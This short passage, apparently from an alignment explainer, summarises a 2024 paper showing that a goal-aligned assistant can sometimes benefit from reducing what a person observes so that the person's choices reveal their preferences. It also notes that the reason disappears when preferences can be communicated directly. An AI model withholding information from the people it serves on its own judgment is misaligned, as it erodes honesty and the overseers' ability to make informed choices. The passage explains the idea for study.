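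A system may also have reasons to withhold information even if it shares the person's goals. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an assistant can sometimes do better by reducing what the person sees. For example, if the person simply picks whatever looks best at the moment, withholding some facts can make their choice reveal a preference that the assistant needs to know. That reason disappears if the person can communicate their preferences directly. If a packing supervisor can tell the arm which items are fragile, the arm doesn't need to withhold information to find out.
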